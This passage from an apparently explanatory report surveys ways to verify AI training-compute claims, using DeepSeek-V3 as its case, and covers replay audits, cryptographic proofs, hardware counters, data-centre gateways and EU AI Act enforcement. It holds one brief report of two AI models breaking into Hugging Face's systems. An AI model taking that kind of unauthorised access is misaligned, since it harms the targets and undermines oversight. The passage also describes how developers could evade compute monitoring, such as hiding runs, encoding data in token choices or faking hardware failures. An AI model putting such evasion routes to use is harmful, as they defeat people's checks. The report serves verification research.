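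*SciCheck* reduces storage by drawing segments after each pass through the data and deleting the unselected checkpoints. The paper acknowledges a weakness in revealing a fixed number of draws gradually, presumably that a developer who has counted the draws can cheat undetected once they run out.

### Why honest replays do not match exactly

An honest developer could fail such a test, because the same training run rarely gives exactly the same result on two computers. The rounding depends on the order in which a chip adds numbers, as it does with a model's outputs.

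Different types of GPU add numbers in different orders because they have different core counts and divide the work differently. Delays in fetching data from memory can also change the order. Software settings can make training repeatable on one type of GPU, but not across types. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) reports accuracies of 89.9%, 90.2% and 90.7% for the same image classifier trained on three types of GPU with the same software version and random seed.

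*Proof-of-Learning* deals with this by accepting small differences. *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022) explains that the verifier sets a tolerance larger than the differences between honest replays but much smaller than the distance between two runs with different random choices. But a forger can keep a false proof's errors within the tolerance, and researchers soon found ways to produce such proofs with little computation. Longer segments make forgery easier because honest differences build up with each step, so the verifier has to set a larger tolerance.

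### Making the replay exact

Srivastava and colleagues remove the differences by rounding. The trainer and the auditor both calculate with more digits than the finished model needs, then round after each layer of the network. Their chips' results differ only in the last few digits, so rounding usually gives both the same value.

Rounding fails when a value lies close to the cutoff between rounding down and rounding up. For example, if the trainer's chip gets 2.4999 and the auditor's gets 2.5001, rounding to whole numbers gives 2 for the trainer and 3 for the auditor. The trainer therefore logs which way it rounded such values, and the auditor rounds them the same way. Values like 2.9999 and 3.0001 don't need to be logged, because both round to 3.

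This method produced identical weights for every pairing of three Nvidia GPU types. The test models were ResNet-50, an image model with 23 million weights, and GPT-2, a language model with 117 million. Training took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long as usual, and auditing took 1.3 to 1.7 times. For GPT-2, the log took about 20 megabytes per step, compared with 2.78 gigabytes for saving the weights. The auditor needed only 20 to 25 of the logged choices per step, but nobody can yet predict which ones.

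The method is "optimistic" because nobody checks a run unless the client becomes suspicious. If that happens, an auditor repeats the whole run and compares the final checkpoint with the trainer's. If the two differ, the auditor and trainer compare their checkpoints from halfway through the run, then keep halving the stretch that contains the first mismatch. With 1,000 checkpoints, it takes about ten comparisons to find that mismatch, and a judge has to repeat only the segment that led to it.

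A full audit of V3 at the reported slowdown would take 3.5 to 4.5 million GPU-hours. If DeepSeek used higher precision, it would also lose much of the speed it gained from 8-bit arithmetic. A verifier could use the rounding log to repeat only a sample of segments, which would avoid most of the auditing computation, but training would still be slower.

More recent work has achieved exact replay on larger models. *ReplayAudit* (2026) fine-tuned models with 7 billion to 14 billion weights and reproduced all 2,100 steps it tested, bit for bit. Its deterministic arithmetic made each step 9% to 11% slower in these runs and 13% slower in a separate benchmark.

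### Measuring how far honest replays differ

*OVIG* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026) keeps a tolerance but sets it more carefully. The setting is a company that pays an outside provider to fine-tune a model. Before the work starts, someone runs part of the task honestly on several types of chip and records how much the results differ. The experiments used nine types of Nvidia chip and one type of AMD chip.

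OVIG compares gradients, the lists of numbers that training uses to decide how to change each weight. Small deviations can be easier to see in the gradients than in the weights, because the update rule may shrink them before they reach the weights. OVIG also checks the whole spread of differences, whereas proof-of-learning adds them into a single distance, which may barely change if a provider tampers with a few weights.

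Su and colleagues tested OVIG on the language models Qwen3-4B and BERT-large, an image classifier, and an image generator. They simulated a provider that skipped a tenth of each batch, reused old gradients, secretly used lower precision, or altered the data. OVIG rejected every tampered segment. With the strictest tolerance, it wrongly rejected at most 0.43% of honest steps, and the normal setting is three times looser. Reusing a tolerance on a different dataset raised that rate to at most 1.1%.

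A harder test used an attacker who knew the rules and pushed the model towards chosen wrong answers as strongly as the check allowed. This changed 86% of the targeted answers from Qwen3-4B when there was no check, but none with OVIG, even when each segment was 2,000 steps long. A version of the proof-of-learning distance test also stopped every attack on Qwen3-4B when it checked single steps, but 31% of attacks succeeded when it checked 400 steps at a time, and all succeeded at 2,000.

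Repeating 5% of the segments added 14.3% overhead to training. Using 2,000-step segments instead of single-step segments reduced storage for a million-step run from 90.6 terabytes to 46 gigabytes. These figures come from fine-tuning only 24.9 million of Qwen3-4B's 4 billion weights, so they are little help in estimating the overhead or storage for pre-training a model of V3's size.

At that rate of checking, a provider that tampers with a single segment has a 95% chance of going undetected. OVIG compensates with a deposit, about $490 in the example, that the provider loses if a check fails. That may deter a provider that wants to save on computing, but it is unlikely to deter a developer that wants to hide the use of smuggled chips, whose possible gain is much larger and harder to estimate. OVIG also needs an honest majority on the committee that repeats the segments, and the committee sees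 the training data.

### Keeping a fast record of every step

In proof-of-learning, a verifier knows only the weights at the ends of each segment. *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes software that makes a log entry for every step. Saving all the weights each time would be far too slow, so the software multiplies each weight matrix by a fixed set of random directions to get a much smaller set of numbers, called a sketch, which it hashes. It also hashes the data and the optimiser state, and links each entry to the one before so that nobody can change an old entry unnoticed.

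Once a step is on record, a random number calculated from the record determines whether to replay it. About 1% of steps are replayed, immediately and on the developer's own machines, so the verifier can later check the record without repeating any training.

The guarantee gets stronger as the number of false steps grows. Training on undeclared data normally changes the optimiser state, which a replay would reveal. If the software replays 1% of steps, the chance that it misses all 300 such false steps in a run is 0.99^300, or about 5%.

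The guarantee is much weaker against someone who edits the weights directly without changing the sketch. After a replay, the software compares only the sketch, the optimiser state and one randomly chosen weight. The guaranteed chance of detecting a hidden edit to 1% of the weights is therefore only 1 in 10,000 per step. In practice, such edits may be hard to make. Liu and Sharma tried to alter a model with 100 million weights without changing its sketch, but the sketch still revealed every altered version they reported.

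They tested the system on language models with 100 million to 2 billion weights. In the main performance tests, which used two GPUs, it added at most 19% to training time and 11% to memory use.

The main weakness is that the recording program runs on the developer's machines. Liu and Sharma scramble its code and assume that the developer cannot forge its behaviour or extract its secrets. This protection may be enough for their main purpose of making published research easier to trust, but a large company or a government would have complete control of the machine and plenty of time to reverse-engineer the program.

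The verifier also needs the exact starting weights. Without them, a developer could start from another company's model and record only the additional training.

Such a record could also help with disputes about distillation. It includes hashes of every short passage in the training data, so someone who has a text can check whether passages from it appear there word for word. If DeepSeek had kept such a record for V3, Anthropic could have looked for Claude's answers in it. A developer could defeat the search by rewording the answers before training on them.

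### Proving a run without revealing it

A zero-knowledge proof lets a developer convince a verifier that it performed a calculation correctly without revealing the private numbers used. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) divides such proofs for AI into three groups. Some show that a given model produced a given output, some that each training step followed from committed data and weights, and others that the training had a particular property.

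Only a proof that covers the training steps can establish how much computing a run took. Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026) call proving the full process "prohibitively expensive" in *zkLLMPoT*. They instead certify how well the finished model performs on text that an auditor chooses. This took 131 seconds for a model with 13 billion weights, counting only the operations they tested. The work required does not depend on the number of training steps, but the result would be the same for a model that performed equally well and took ten times as much computing to train.

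Proofs of training are slow to produce because the software must turn every multiplication and addition into equations over whole numbers and then prove that the equations hold. Earlier systems also replaced the chips' rounded arithmetic with an approximation, so they did not prove exactly what the chips had calculated. One system that Srivastava and colleagues examined needed 22 minutes to prove a single training step on 16 images, for a model with only 10 million weights. Their method took 6 seconds for a similar task.

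By one published estimate, such proofs add an overhead of about 500,000 times the original training compute. For DeepSeek-V3, that would be 1.3 trillion GPU-hours, or about 74,000 years on DeepSeek's cluster.

*Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, 2026) argues that a different design would add only 2% to 10% to the developer's costs. The developer would commit to its data, starting weights and a description of the training procedure before the run, then publish hashes of intermediate results throughout. A device on the network cables would hash the traffic between servers so that the developer could not fabricate a run.

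An auditor could then challenge any step. The developer would repeat that step on ordinary GPUs and prove that a random sample of the resulting numbers was correct. Most of the saving comes from this sampling. If 1% of the numbers in a table are wrong, the probability that a check of 4,605 random entries misses them all is about 10^−20.

Proving one complete step of a model like Llama 3.1 405B would still take about seven hours on 1,024 GPUs and cost $14,000. Most challenges would cover much less than a complete step. A reasonable mix of challenges over a whole run would cost an estimated $326,000, about 0.3% of an assumed training budget of $100 million.

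Checking only the amount of compute would cost even less, at $15,000 to $25,000. The network device could count the steps, and random checks could reveal undeclared data. If a developer trained on twice as much text as it had declared, about half of its steps would use text missing from the commitment, and seven random checks would catch this 99% of the time. For V3, such checks could have confirmed the figure of 14.8 trillion tokens, which can't be confirmed by arithmetic alone.

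Nobody has built the system, and most of these figures are estimates. However, the overhead of making training exactly repeatable was measured at 1.6% to 8.2% for a Llama model with 7 billion weights on eight H100s. Some ways of dividing a larger model among chips would slow the communication between them by 64% or more unless someone wrote new software.

The paper lists thirteen open problems. The most serious is that nobody has produced a zero-knowledge proof of a full language model's backward pass, the half of training that calculates how to change the weights, in the chips' own arithmetic. The paper sets a first target of only a million weights and states that failure would mean redesigning the whole protocol. Another problem is that faulty chips occasionally give a wrong answer without warning, perhaps once every 10,000 to 100,000 GPU-hours. At that rate, V3's pre-training would have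 contained between 27 and 270 such errors, which a verifier would need to distinguish from cheating.

The design does not yet cover mixture-of-experts models such as DeepSeek's V3. The choice of experts for each token in these models depends on the data, so the developer would have to commit to those choices as well. The design also leaves out training spread over several data centres and reinforcement learning, which DeepSeek used to turn V3 into R1. According to the paper, a deployable proof of concept should take about three years, or until around the middle of 2029.

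### Comparing the methods

| Method | Largest test | Extra cost | Who sees the training data | Who or what the verifier must trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shavit's scheme | None | 6% for 60 replays of V3, plus storage | Only the neutral cluster | The cluster and the chips' firmware |
| Rounding logs | 117 million weights | 20–40% more training time, plus a slower full repeat for an audit | The auditor | At least one honest auditor |
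| OVIG | 4 billion weights, a small part of them trained | 14.3% | The committee | An honest majority of the committee |
| Training Witnesses | 2 billion weights | Up to 19% more time | Only the developer, unless it chooses to disclose | A program on the developer's machines |
| Zero-knowledge blueprint | Not built | 2–10% (estimate) | Only the developer | The network device and the proof software |

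The overheads are not directly comparable, because the methods check different amounts of training on very different models. For all of the methods, scale is a bigger obstacle than overhead. Even the largest model in Training Witnesses had less than 1% as many weights as V3.

V3's design could also make replay harder. V3 is a mixture of experts, so a tiny rounding difference can send a token to a different expert and make the results diverge suddenly. The language models in the OVIG and Training Witnesses experiments were all dense, so an honest replay of V3 might fail a tolerance that works for Qwen3-4B. Exact replay would avoid this problem, but the verifier would need chips and software that round the same way as DeepSeek's.

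Of these methods, repeating segments on a neutral cluster seems the most realistic for a model like V3. It protects the training data and needs no new cryptography. But it requires a cluster that both sides trust, which could be hard for a Chinese company and an American regulator to arrange.

### What DeepSeek would need for a check of V3

None of these methods works on a model whose developer did not keep a transcript. The finished weights combine the effects of all the training steps, and nobody can separate those effects. Training a second V3 in front of witnesses would show that the recipe works, but not that DeepSeek followed it in 2024.

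To let someone check the original run now, DeepSeek would need:

- checkpoints from throughout the run, including the optimiser state;
- the 14.8 trillion training tokens in their original order;
- the training code, software versions, random seeds and settings, including how it divided the model among 2,048 chips;
- H800s, or other chips that round in the same way;
- evidence that these files date from the time of the run.

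DeepSeek reported that it never had to return to an earlier checkpoint, so it was probably saving some in case it did. But a developer that saves checkpoints only for recovery has little reason to keep hundreds of them for two years. The starting weights may be easier to replace, since Unemployment Labs matched V3 to Hopper chips, which implies that it found the seed for at least some of those weights.

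The dates would be the hardest part to prove. If DeepSeek published hashes of its files today, they would show only that the files existed today, and the company would have had almost two years to alter them. A backup that an independent company had held since 2024 would be better evidence. Without one, a late transcript could still provide some evidence if every sampled segment replayed exactly, because it would be very hard to construct a false path that leads to V3's real weights. If the segments matched only within a tolerance, the transcript would be much less convincing.

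A successful replay would confirm the amount of training data in the recorded run. The verifier could also test DeepSeek's count of GPU-hours directly by timing the segments on H800s. Neither the match in the weights nor a replay could show whether the original run used H800s or H100s, and DeepSeek can no longer collect signed reports from that run.

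## Tying the record to the released model and accounting for unrecorded computing

A replay can confirm that a training transcript leads to a particular set of weights. To support a public claim about a model, the developer also has to show that those are the weights people download, and that the transcript covers all the computing the claim is about. The first is easy to show with existing cryptography, but the second is much harder, and the proposals for it are still mostly designs.

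### Signing the weights and the claims together

To tie a record to a model, the developer hashes the released files, puts the hash in the record next to the claims about code, data, chips and dates, and signs the whole record. Anyone who downloads the model can hash the files again and compare the two hashes. If DeepSeek had signed such a record for V3, nobody could pass it off as a record of R1, because changing even one weight produces a different hash.

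Hashing and signing a model's files takes minutes, even for very large models. Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem*, hashed and signed the files of Llama 3.1 405B, about 2,276 gigabytes, in 32 minutes on a large server. The signing step took less than a second. At that rate, V3 would take about ten minutes.

They used Sigstore, a project that helps software developers sign their work. It gives the developer a certificate that links a temporary key to an account the developer controls, then records the signature in a public log that people can add to but not delete from. If DeepSeek had signed and logged each version of its V3 report, anyone could check whether "our cluster" once read "our own cluster", as Lambert quoted it.

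A compressed or fine-tuned copy of a model has a different hash from the original, so it needs its own record, which should include the hash of the model it was made from. A chain of these records would document a model's lineage, but only if every developer in the chain kept one, and developers are far from doing so. Hugging Face already lets developers sign their uploads by another method, but Meiklejohn and colleagues cite research that found signatures on fewer than 2% of its models.

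### What a signed record could contain

Software companies often list the components of a program in a "bill of materials", and several groups have extended the idea to AI models. In *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (2026), Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos propose six kinds of training claim, which the developer would sign and tie to the model's hash. The last column shows how each claim could help someone check a compute history.

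| Claim | Contents | Possible use |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Dataset versions, hashes and sampling rules | Checking the token count and looking for another model's answers |
| Code | Training scripts, configuration and version | Repeating the right procedure |
| Software environment | Library versions and system image | Getting a replay to match |
| Training settings | Batch size, learning rate, random seeds (hashed) | Regenerating the starting weights |
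| Computing | Chip type and driver version (hashed) | Distinguishing an H800 from an H100 |
| Run | Start and end times, hashes of logs and outputs | Checking the length of the run |

The list has no entry for the number of chips, GPU-hours, price or location. For V3, the start and end times would confirm that pre-training took about 54 days, but a verifier would also need the number of chips to calculate the GPU-hours. The logs might contain the number of chips, but the record includes only a hash of them, so the developer would have to provide the logs themselves.

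Hashing the chip type is meant to keep it private until the developer chooses to reveal it. But there are few types of AI chip and not many driver versions, so an outsider could hash each likely combination until one matched, unless the developer had included a secret random number in the hashed data.

These gaps are understandable, since Tan and colleagues designed the scheme to protect companies that download models. A "promotion gate" would check each model's record, scan its files, and then admit, quarantine or block it. In their example, a team downloads a model that has no identified signer and comes in a file format that can run hidden code when opened. The gate quarantines the model and lists what is missing. Tan and colleagues plan to test the gate on malicious software packages, malicious models and models with hidden backdoors, but have not reported any results.

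### Why a signature does not make a claim true

A signature shows that the holder of a key approved a statement. DeepSeek could sign a record claiming 2.788 million GPU-hours, and the signature would be valid whether the real figure was 2 million or 10 million. Signing still makes lying riskier, because the developer cannot later deny making the claim or quietly change it. To make the claim more credible, someone or something other than the developer has to produce the record.

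One option is for an outside platform to do the training. In *AIBoMGen*, Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues (2026) built a prototype in which the developer uploads a dataset, a starting model and settings. The platform trains the model, hashes the inputs and outputs, records the software and resources used, and signs a bill of materials with its own key. The developer never gets direct access to the machines.

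Vandendriessche and colleagues tested the platform on one computer with an RTX 3060, a graphics card for personal computers. Training jobs lasted from 13 seconds to almost 4 minutes, and producing the record took about 0.4 seconds however long the job was. This is a good sign for the overhead, but such small tests are weak evidence about a run on thousands of chips with terabytes of data to hash. They write that the platform reliably detects altered files, but they evaluated its security by reasoning about possible attacks and defences, and they report no success rates for real attacks.

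The platform is trustworthy only because it restricts what developers can do. It accepts a few approved types of training job in one software library and refuses custom code, because such code could falsify the record. DeepSeek could not have trained V3 this way, because it wrote its own low-level code for communication between chips. It would also have had to give its training data to the platform's operator.

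The other option is to have the hardware produce the record. Aguirre and Millet (2024), in *Verifiable Training of AI Models*, describe AICert, a prototype by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from AI, and the security company Mithril Security. It uses a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip found in most servers:

1. While the server starts, the TPM records hashes of its firmware and important system files.
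2. The system adds hashes of the training procedure and the data.
3. After training, it adds a hash of the finished weights.
4. The TPM signs a certificate that covers all of these.

If the developer substituted a different training program, the hashes would change and the verifier would notice. The verifier therefore relies on the TPM, its signing key and the measured software, rather than on the developer's word, for evidence that this code and data produced these weights. It also has to trust Microsoft, because the prototype runs on Azure with a virtual TPM.

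Aguirre and Millet call the resulting proof "irrefutable", which is too strong because they had not tested the system's robustness and no outside party had audited it. The system also worked only for fine-tuning, so a certificate for a model fine-tuned from V3 would cover the fine-tuning but none of the 2.788 million GPU-hours used to train V3.

### How a true record can hide ten earlier runs

A valid record proves that a developer did at least a certain amount of computing. To support a claim of low cost, the developer must also show that it did no more than that.

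Suppose a developer owns 2,048 chips for a year, which gives it 17.94 million GPU-hours. It does ten training runs of a million GPU-hours each, learns from its mistakes, and then trains the model it releases. It keeps a perfect record of that final run.

| Use of the chips | GPU-hours | Rental value at $2 per hour | In the record? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten earlier runs | 10.00 million | $20.0 million | No |
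| Final run | 2.79 million | $5.6 million | Yes |
| Serving users, testing and idle time | 5.15 million | $10.3 million | No |
| Total | 17.94 million | $35.9 million | |

Every check of the record would succeed. The hash would match the released weights, the chips' signatures would be genuine, and a replay would reproduce each segment. The developer could truthfully publish a cost of $5.6 million, although the eleven runs together cost $25.6 million.

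A verifier might be able to discover the earlier runs from the final one, depending on what the developer carried over. If the final run started from an earlier run's weights, checking the starting weights would reveal the earlier run. If an earlier model wrote some of the training data, inspecting the data might reveal that model's use. But if the developer only learned that one learning rate worked better than another, the final run would include the better learning rate but no evidence of the million GPU-hours used to find it.

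DeepSeek said that its cost figure for V3 excluded earlier experiments, but even a perfect record of the training run would not have shown how much those experiments cost. Claims about hardware have the same problem, because a record of a run on H800s does not show that the developer also used them for its experiments.

Researchers have made several proposals for counting the rest of a developer's computing:

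| Proposal | Stage of development | Cost | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare recorded work with a chip inventory | Concept | Mainly record-keeping and inspections | Chips missing from the inventory |
| Put a trusted counter next to each AI chip | Concept, though some components exist | Several years of development and extra hardware | Chips without the counter |
| Hash all data entering and leaving | Design and software simulation | Up to €22.5 million to store a year of data for 100,000 chips | Work whose results stay inside |
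| Repeat random samples of all recorded work | Working draft | Target of under 10% of the hardware's cost, ideally under 1% | Traffic within a large training cluster |

### Comparing recorded work with a chip inventory

A verifier who knows how many chips a developer has can work out how much computing the chips could have done, subtract the recorded work, and ask the developer about the rest. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) calls this "compute accounting". In the example, the developer would have to explain 15.15 million GPU-hours outside the final run, either by disclosing the ten earlier runs or by falsely describing them as something else, such as idle time.

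The inventory has to be nearly complete. SemiAnalysis's estimate for DeepSeek is 50,000 Hopper chips. If an inventory missed 1% of them, those 500 chips could do 4.4 million GPU-hours of work in a year, more than V3's entire final run used.

To prevent this, Petrie and colleagues suggest that an international body could monitor chip factories and register every powerful AI chip. That would work better for new chips than for those already sold, and someone could still stockpile unregistered chips or consumer graphics cards. If the Chip Security Act became law, the location records it permits could supply part of an inventory, but only for exported American chips.

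A developer could also hide work on registered chips by making a recorded run look less efficient than it was. Suppose V3's chips averaged 400 trillion FLOP per second, not the 343 trillion that DeepSeek's figures imply, and the developer used the difference for an unrecorded experiment. Over the whole of pre-training, the experiment would use 5.5 × 10^23 FLOP, about a sixth of V3's reported pre-training compute, without adding any GPU-hours. A verifier who counted only hours would miss it, so they would also need to know how fast the recorded job should have run.

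### Putting a trusted counter next to each AI chip

Petrie and colleagues propose that the hardware do this accounting. In their design, a tamper-proof enclosure contains an AI chip and a simpler "guarantee processor", through which all data and instructions to and from the AI chip must pass. If someone tries to open the enclosure, the device erases the secret key it uses to sign statements.

The guarantee processor counts the operations that go into each intermediate result and passes the count along in a signed receipt. When another chip uses that result, that chip's guarantee processor adds the new operations to the total. The receipts for the finished weights would therefore lead back to the random starting values. Processors could also combine receipts to keep details private, so that a developer could prove a model took less than 10^25 FLOP without revealing the exact number.

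These receipts alone would not reveal the ten earlier runs, because no data from them went into the final weights. The developer would also have to produce receipts for everything else its chips did, including idle time, and show that the total matched the chips' capacity. Someone could also try to bring in unrecorded computing through text that another model had written. The authors consider this problem unsolved but probably solvable.

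The same device could enforce rules, for example by halting a training run that exceeds a compute limit. That makes the proposal more controversial, since whoever set the rules would have power over every chip bound by them. Petrie and colleagues note that the device could instead work in a verification-only mode, in which it couldn't block anything.

They are confident that some version is feasible, but expect that strong physical security and good verification software could take several years. Early versions might use network cards as guarantee processors and protect the servers with locks, seals and cameras.

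Rival countries would also have to trust the same processor. Petrie and colleagues would publish the whole design and let experts take sample chips apart. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a 2026 working draft published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Cankaya thinks researchers should give low priority to developing a processor that rivals would both trust. Researchers have shown that a manufacturer can sabotage a chip by changing how it treats the silicon, without altering the visible circuit. Specialists in nuclear arms control also spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides could trust, and succeeded only with very simple devices. These problems are serious for a treaty between the United States and China, but much less so for a domestic regulator that already trusts the chip's maker.

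### Recording everything that enters and leaves a data centre

Another approach leaves the AI chips alone and watches the cables. In April 2026, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, described a gateway through which all data entering or leaving a data centre would pass:

1. The gateway removes places where someone could hide a message, such as unused fields in the network data and small variations in timing.
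2. It hashes the contents and sends only the hashes to the verifier. The developer receives a copy of the same signal through a glass splitter, so it can check that nothing else leaks out.
3. The developer stores the original data.
4. Later, the verifier picks some hashes, and the developer has to supply the matching data to a secure facility. The facility repeats the computation and checks that the declared work produces the same output.

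As with a training transcript, the hashes stop the developer from inventing a different history afterwards. Neither side has to trust the other's processors, because each can monitor what those processors send.

The cost looks manageable. The authors assume 100,000 chips that together produce 200 million tokens a second for users. If the system wraps every token separately in 200 bytes of data, a year's output fills 1,260 petabytes, or about 45,000 hard drives. At €500 each, the drives cost €22.5 million, less than 1% of the cost of such a data centre, and sending several tokens together would greatly reduce that. The estimate covers only the drives. Nobody has built the gateway, though stock exchanges and military networks use similar components.

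Hidden messages in the model's own answers are the largest remaining leak. Small rounding differences leave some freedom in which token a model chooses, and a developer could use that freedom to encode data. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a cluster of 200,000 chips could leak 40 megabits per second this way, enough to send out a model of V3's size in about a day and a half. Exact replay would prevent most of this leakage.

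But the gateway is poorly suited to finding the ten earlier runs. It is designed to stop a developer from getting the results of secret work out of the building, and the useful result of an experiment can be tiny. Reporting which of 16 settings worked best takes only four bits. Even with other defences in place, the developer could signal about 1,000 bits a day by faking hardware failures at chosen moments, enough to report the results of 250 such experiments daily.

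Repeated training on the same data creates a similar problem. V3's training data would cross the boundary once on the way in, and the finished model would cross it on the way out. If the developer had trained ten other models on that data and deleted them, the traffic could look almost the same. To rule out such extra training, the verifier would have to show that the declared work had kept the chips fully occupied. The gateway would not cover an undeclared data centre at all.

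### Repeating random samples of all recorded work

The MIRI draft combines a gateway of this kind with random audits. The developer would label all its recorded traffic, for example as answers to users or file transfers. The verifier would then choose samples, and at least three separate computer systems would repeat the work in a sealed room inside the developer's data centre. The developer would trust one system, the verifier another, and a third party the third. The systems would release a verdict only if they agreed, and the data would never leave the building.

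The odds are the same as for replayed training segments. If 300 random samples all pass, the verifier can be 95% confident that less than 1% of the records are false, however large the data centre is. Large hidden runs would be easy to catch. In the example, each earlier run used 5.6% of the year's chip time. If the developer had labelled one of them as ordinary user traffic, 60 random checks, each covering the same amount of chip time, would have a 97% chance of catching it.

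However, sampling works only if the records cover all the chips' time. Cankaya suggests two ways to find gaps. One is to simulate how much memory and processing the declared work needs, and compare that with what the chips produced. The other is to fill a machine's memory with random data and demand pieces of it back within a strict time limit. A machine secretly storing another model would not have room for all the random data. Filling the fast memory would take tens of minutes and filling the disks hours, so the developer would lose working time at each check.

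Training is harder to monitor than serving users. A few hundred chips can answer users' questions largely on their own, so the boundary around them can be small and the traffic across it modest. In a large training run, thousands of chips constantly exchange huge amounts of data. The verifier would have to either put the boundary around the whole cluster, which would hide experiments run inside it, or tap the much faster connections within the cluster. Cankaya expects those taps would have to record random samples of the traffic, and it is still unclear whether passive taps work well enough at such speeds.

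The system would also need a way to handle honest mistakes. A failed check could result from a faulty chip, an error in the audit software, or cheating, and a developer caught cheating could blame a malfunction. The draft calls for tests to measure the false alarm rate and an agreed procedure for investigating false alarms, but doesn't specify the procedure. Its cost figures are targets the system would have to meet to be politically acceptable, not measurements.

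### Runs divided among cloud providers

A developer that rents its chips can divide one run among several accounts or companies, so that providers see only small jobs. *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026) calls this "compute structuring", by analogy with splitting bank deposits to stay below a reporting limit. If providers had to report jobs above 10^24 FLOP, V3's pre-training would be more than three times the limit, but each of four equal parts would fall below it.

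Seferis and Fist distinguish two ways of dividing a training run. In the simpler one, each job continues from the previous job's weights, so the technical work hardly changes. In the other, several groups of chips train at the same time and exchange updates. This normally requires very fast connections, although recent methods need about 500 times less communication. The experiments they cite used small models of up to about a billion weights and only four servers of eight chips each, so it is uncertain how well those methods would work for a frontier model. A developer could also disguise training as some other kind of computing, whether or not the run is divided.

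A single provider may be unable to tell that a job it runs is part of a larger one. Seferis and Fist therefore propose that providers pool information. Each provider would verify its customers' identities and record which chips they rented, for how long, and how much data they moved, but not their code or training data. Providers would report large jobs to one another or to a central body, which could add up each customer's total computing use and look for jobs that might be parts of a larger one.

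The authors argue that most of this information already exists, because providers need it for billing and maintenance. The main difficulty is sharing it, which requires agreement between competing companies and between countries. The method doesn't have to stop every divided run. The authors assume a developer wants to finish within about 18 months, so if avoiding detection stretched the run to three years or more, the model would be out of date before it was ready.

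Seferis and Fist analyze the ways a developer might divide its work and conclude that detection is probably feasible. Their argument is convincing for large, cooperative cloud companies, but it assumes that fewer than ten providers can support frontier training and that those providers take part. These assumptions may not hold for Chinese developers. DeepSeek described V3's chips as "our cluster", so there may have been no cloud provider to report the run. If the disputed financing documents are accurate, Moonshot rented chips from a self-described drone distributor. A monitoring system that covered only the largest providers would miss both.

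## Deciding who must keep records, who checks them and what they contain

A developer needs records made during the run to prove a compute history, and it has little reason to keep them unless a law, a customer or a supplier requires it. Two sets of rules now require some of the information. The EU's AI Act makes developers document the computing and energy behind a model. An American rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 makes data centres find out whether they are supplying large amounts of computing to Chinese companies. Nobody has to link the European documents about the model to the American information about the customer and the chips.

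### What the EU asks developers to document

Under the AI Act, models like DeepSeek-V3 are "general-purpose AI models". Annex XI lists what their developers' technical documentation must contain, including the computing resources used for training, the training time, and the model's known or estimated energy consumption. The list does not include chip type, location or price.

The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines describe two ways to estimate training compute. A developer can multiply the number of chips by the running time, the peak speed and the utilisation, or use the 6ND rule. It may choose another method if it believes the result is accurate to within 30%. A developer that has measured its own utilisation can check one method against the other. Outsiders normally can't, because they have to work out the utilisation from the 6ND estimate.

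For V3's pre-training, a 30% margin is about 800,000 GPU-hours, or $1.6 million at DeepSeek's assumed rental rate. That would hardly change the dispute over V3, but the same margin matters near a legal threshold. Cunningham's figures for Meituan's LongCat-2.0 give 1.0 × 10^25 FLOP, almost exactly the amount above which the Act presumes systemic risk. With a 30% margin, the true figure could be from 0.7 to 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, so two estimates made in good faith could put the same run on opposite sides of the threshold.

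The energy entry may not be an independent check on the compute entry, because Annex XI lets a developer that does not know how much energy it used estimate the figure from the computing resources. At one to two kilowatts per chip, V3's 2.788 million GPU-hours would come to between 2,800 and 5,600 megawatt-hours. A developer that reported only half its GPU-hours would also halve its energy estimate, so the two entries would still agree. An electricity bill would be an independent check, but the Act does not require one.

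The developer keeps this documentation out of public view and supplies it on request to national authorities or to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. Officials must protect any trade secrets in it. Companies that build products on the model are entitled to different information, which leaves out training compute. Developers must also publish a summary of the content they trained on, as Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) notes, but the summary does not cover compute.

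V3, the model at the centre of the best-known dispute about training compute, may never need such a file. Models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The Act also exempts models with a free and open-source licence from the documentation duty unless they pose systemic risk. V3's estimated 3 × 10^24 FLOP is well below the threshold at which the Act presumes such risk, so if its licence qualifies, its developer does not have to give the EU a compute figure.

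### How far the AI Office can check

The AI Office has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents and information, evaluate models and obtain access to them, order corrections, and impose fines, according to 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, and the Commission can also restrict a model's access to the market (Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Supplying false information in reply to a formal request is also grounds for a fine.

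The office sent its first formal requests to model developers on 24 August (Mätzler, 2026, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). It could use the same power to ask for cluster logs or rental invoices, which would be real evidence about a compute figure. Evaluating the model would not help much, because its scores do not show how much compute was used to train it.

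Developers can record their compute and energy figures without having anyone independent verify them. The AI Office does not appear to have published a check of any developer's figures. Its evaluation unit has a staff of only 36, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). According to 高, Brando Benifei, who steered the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU learned from a company blog post that two OpenAI models had broken into Hugging Face's systems. If officials learn of a public break-in that way, they are unlikely to discover an undeclared training run on their own.

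The office's confidential channel for whistleblowers may be more useful here than its technical powers, because an engineer who worked on ten abandoned runs knows about them even if the final run's record doesn't include them.

### The American licence for remote access

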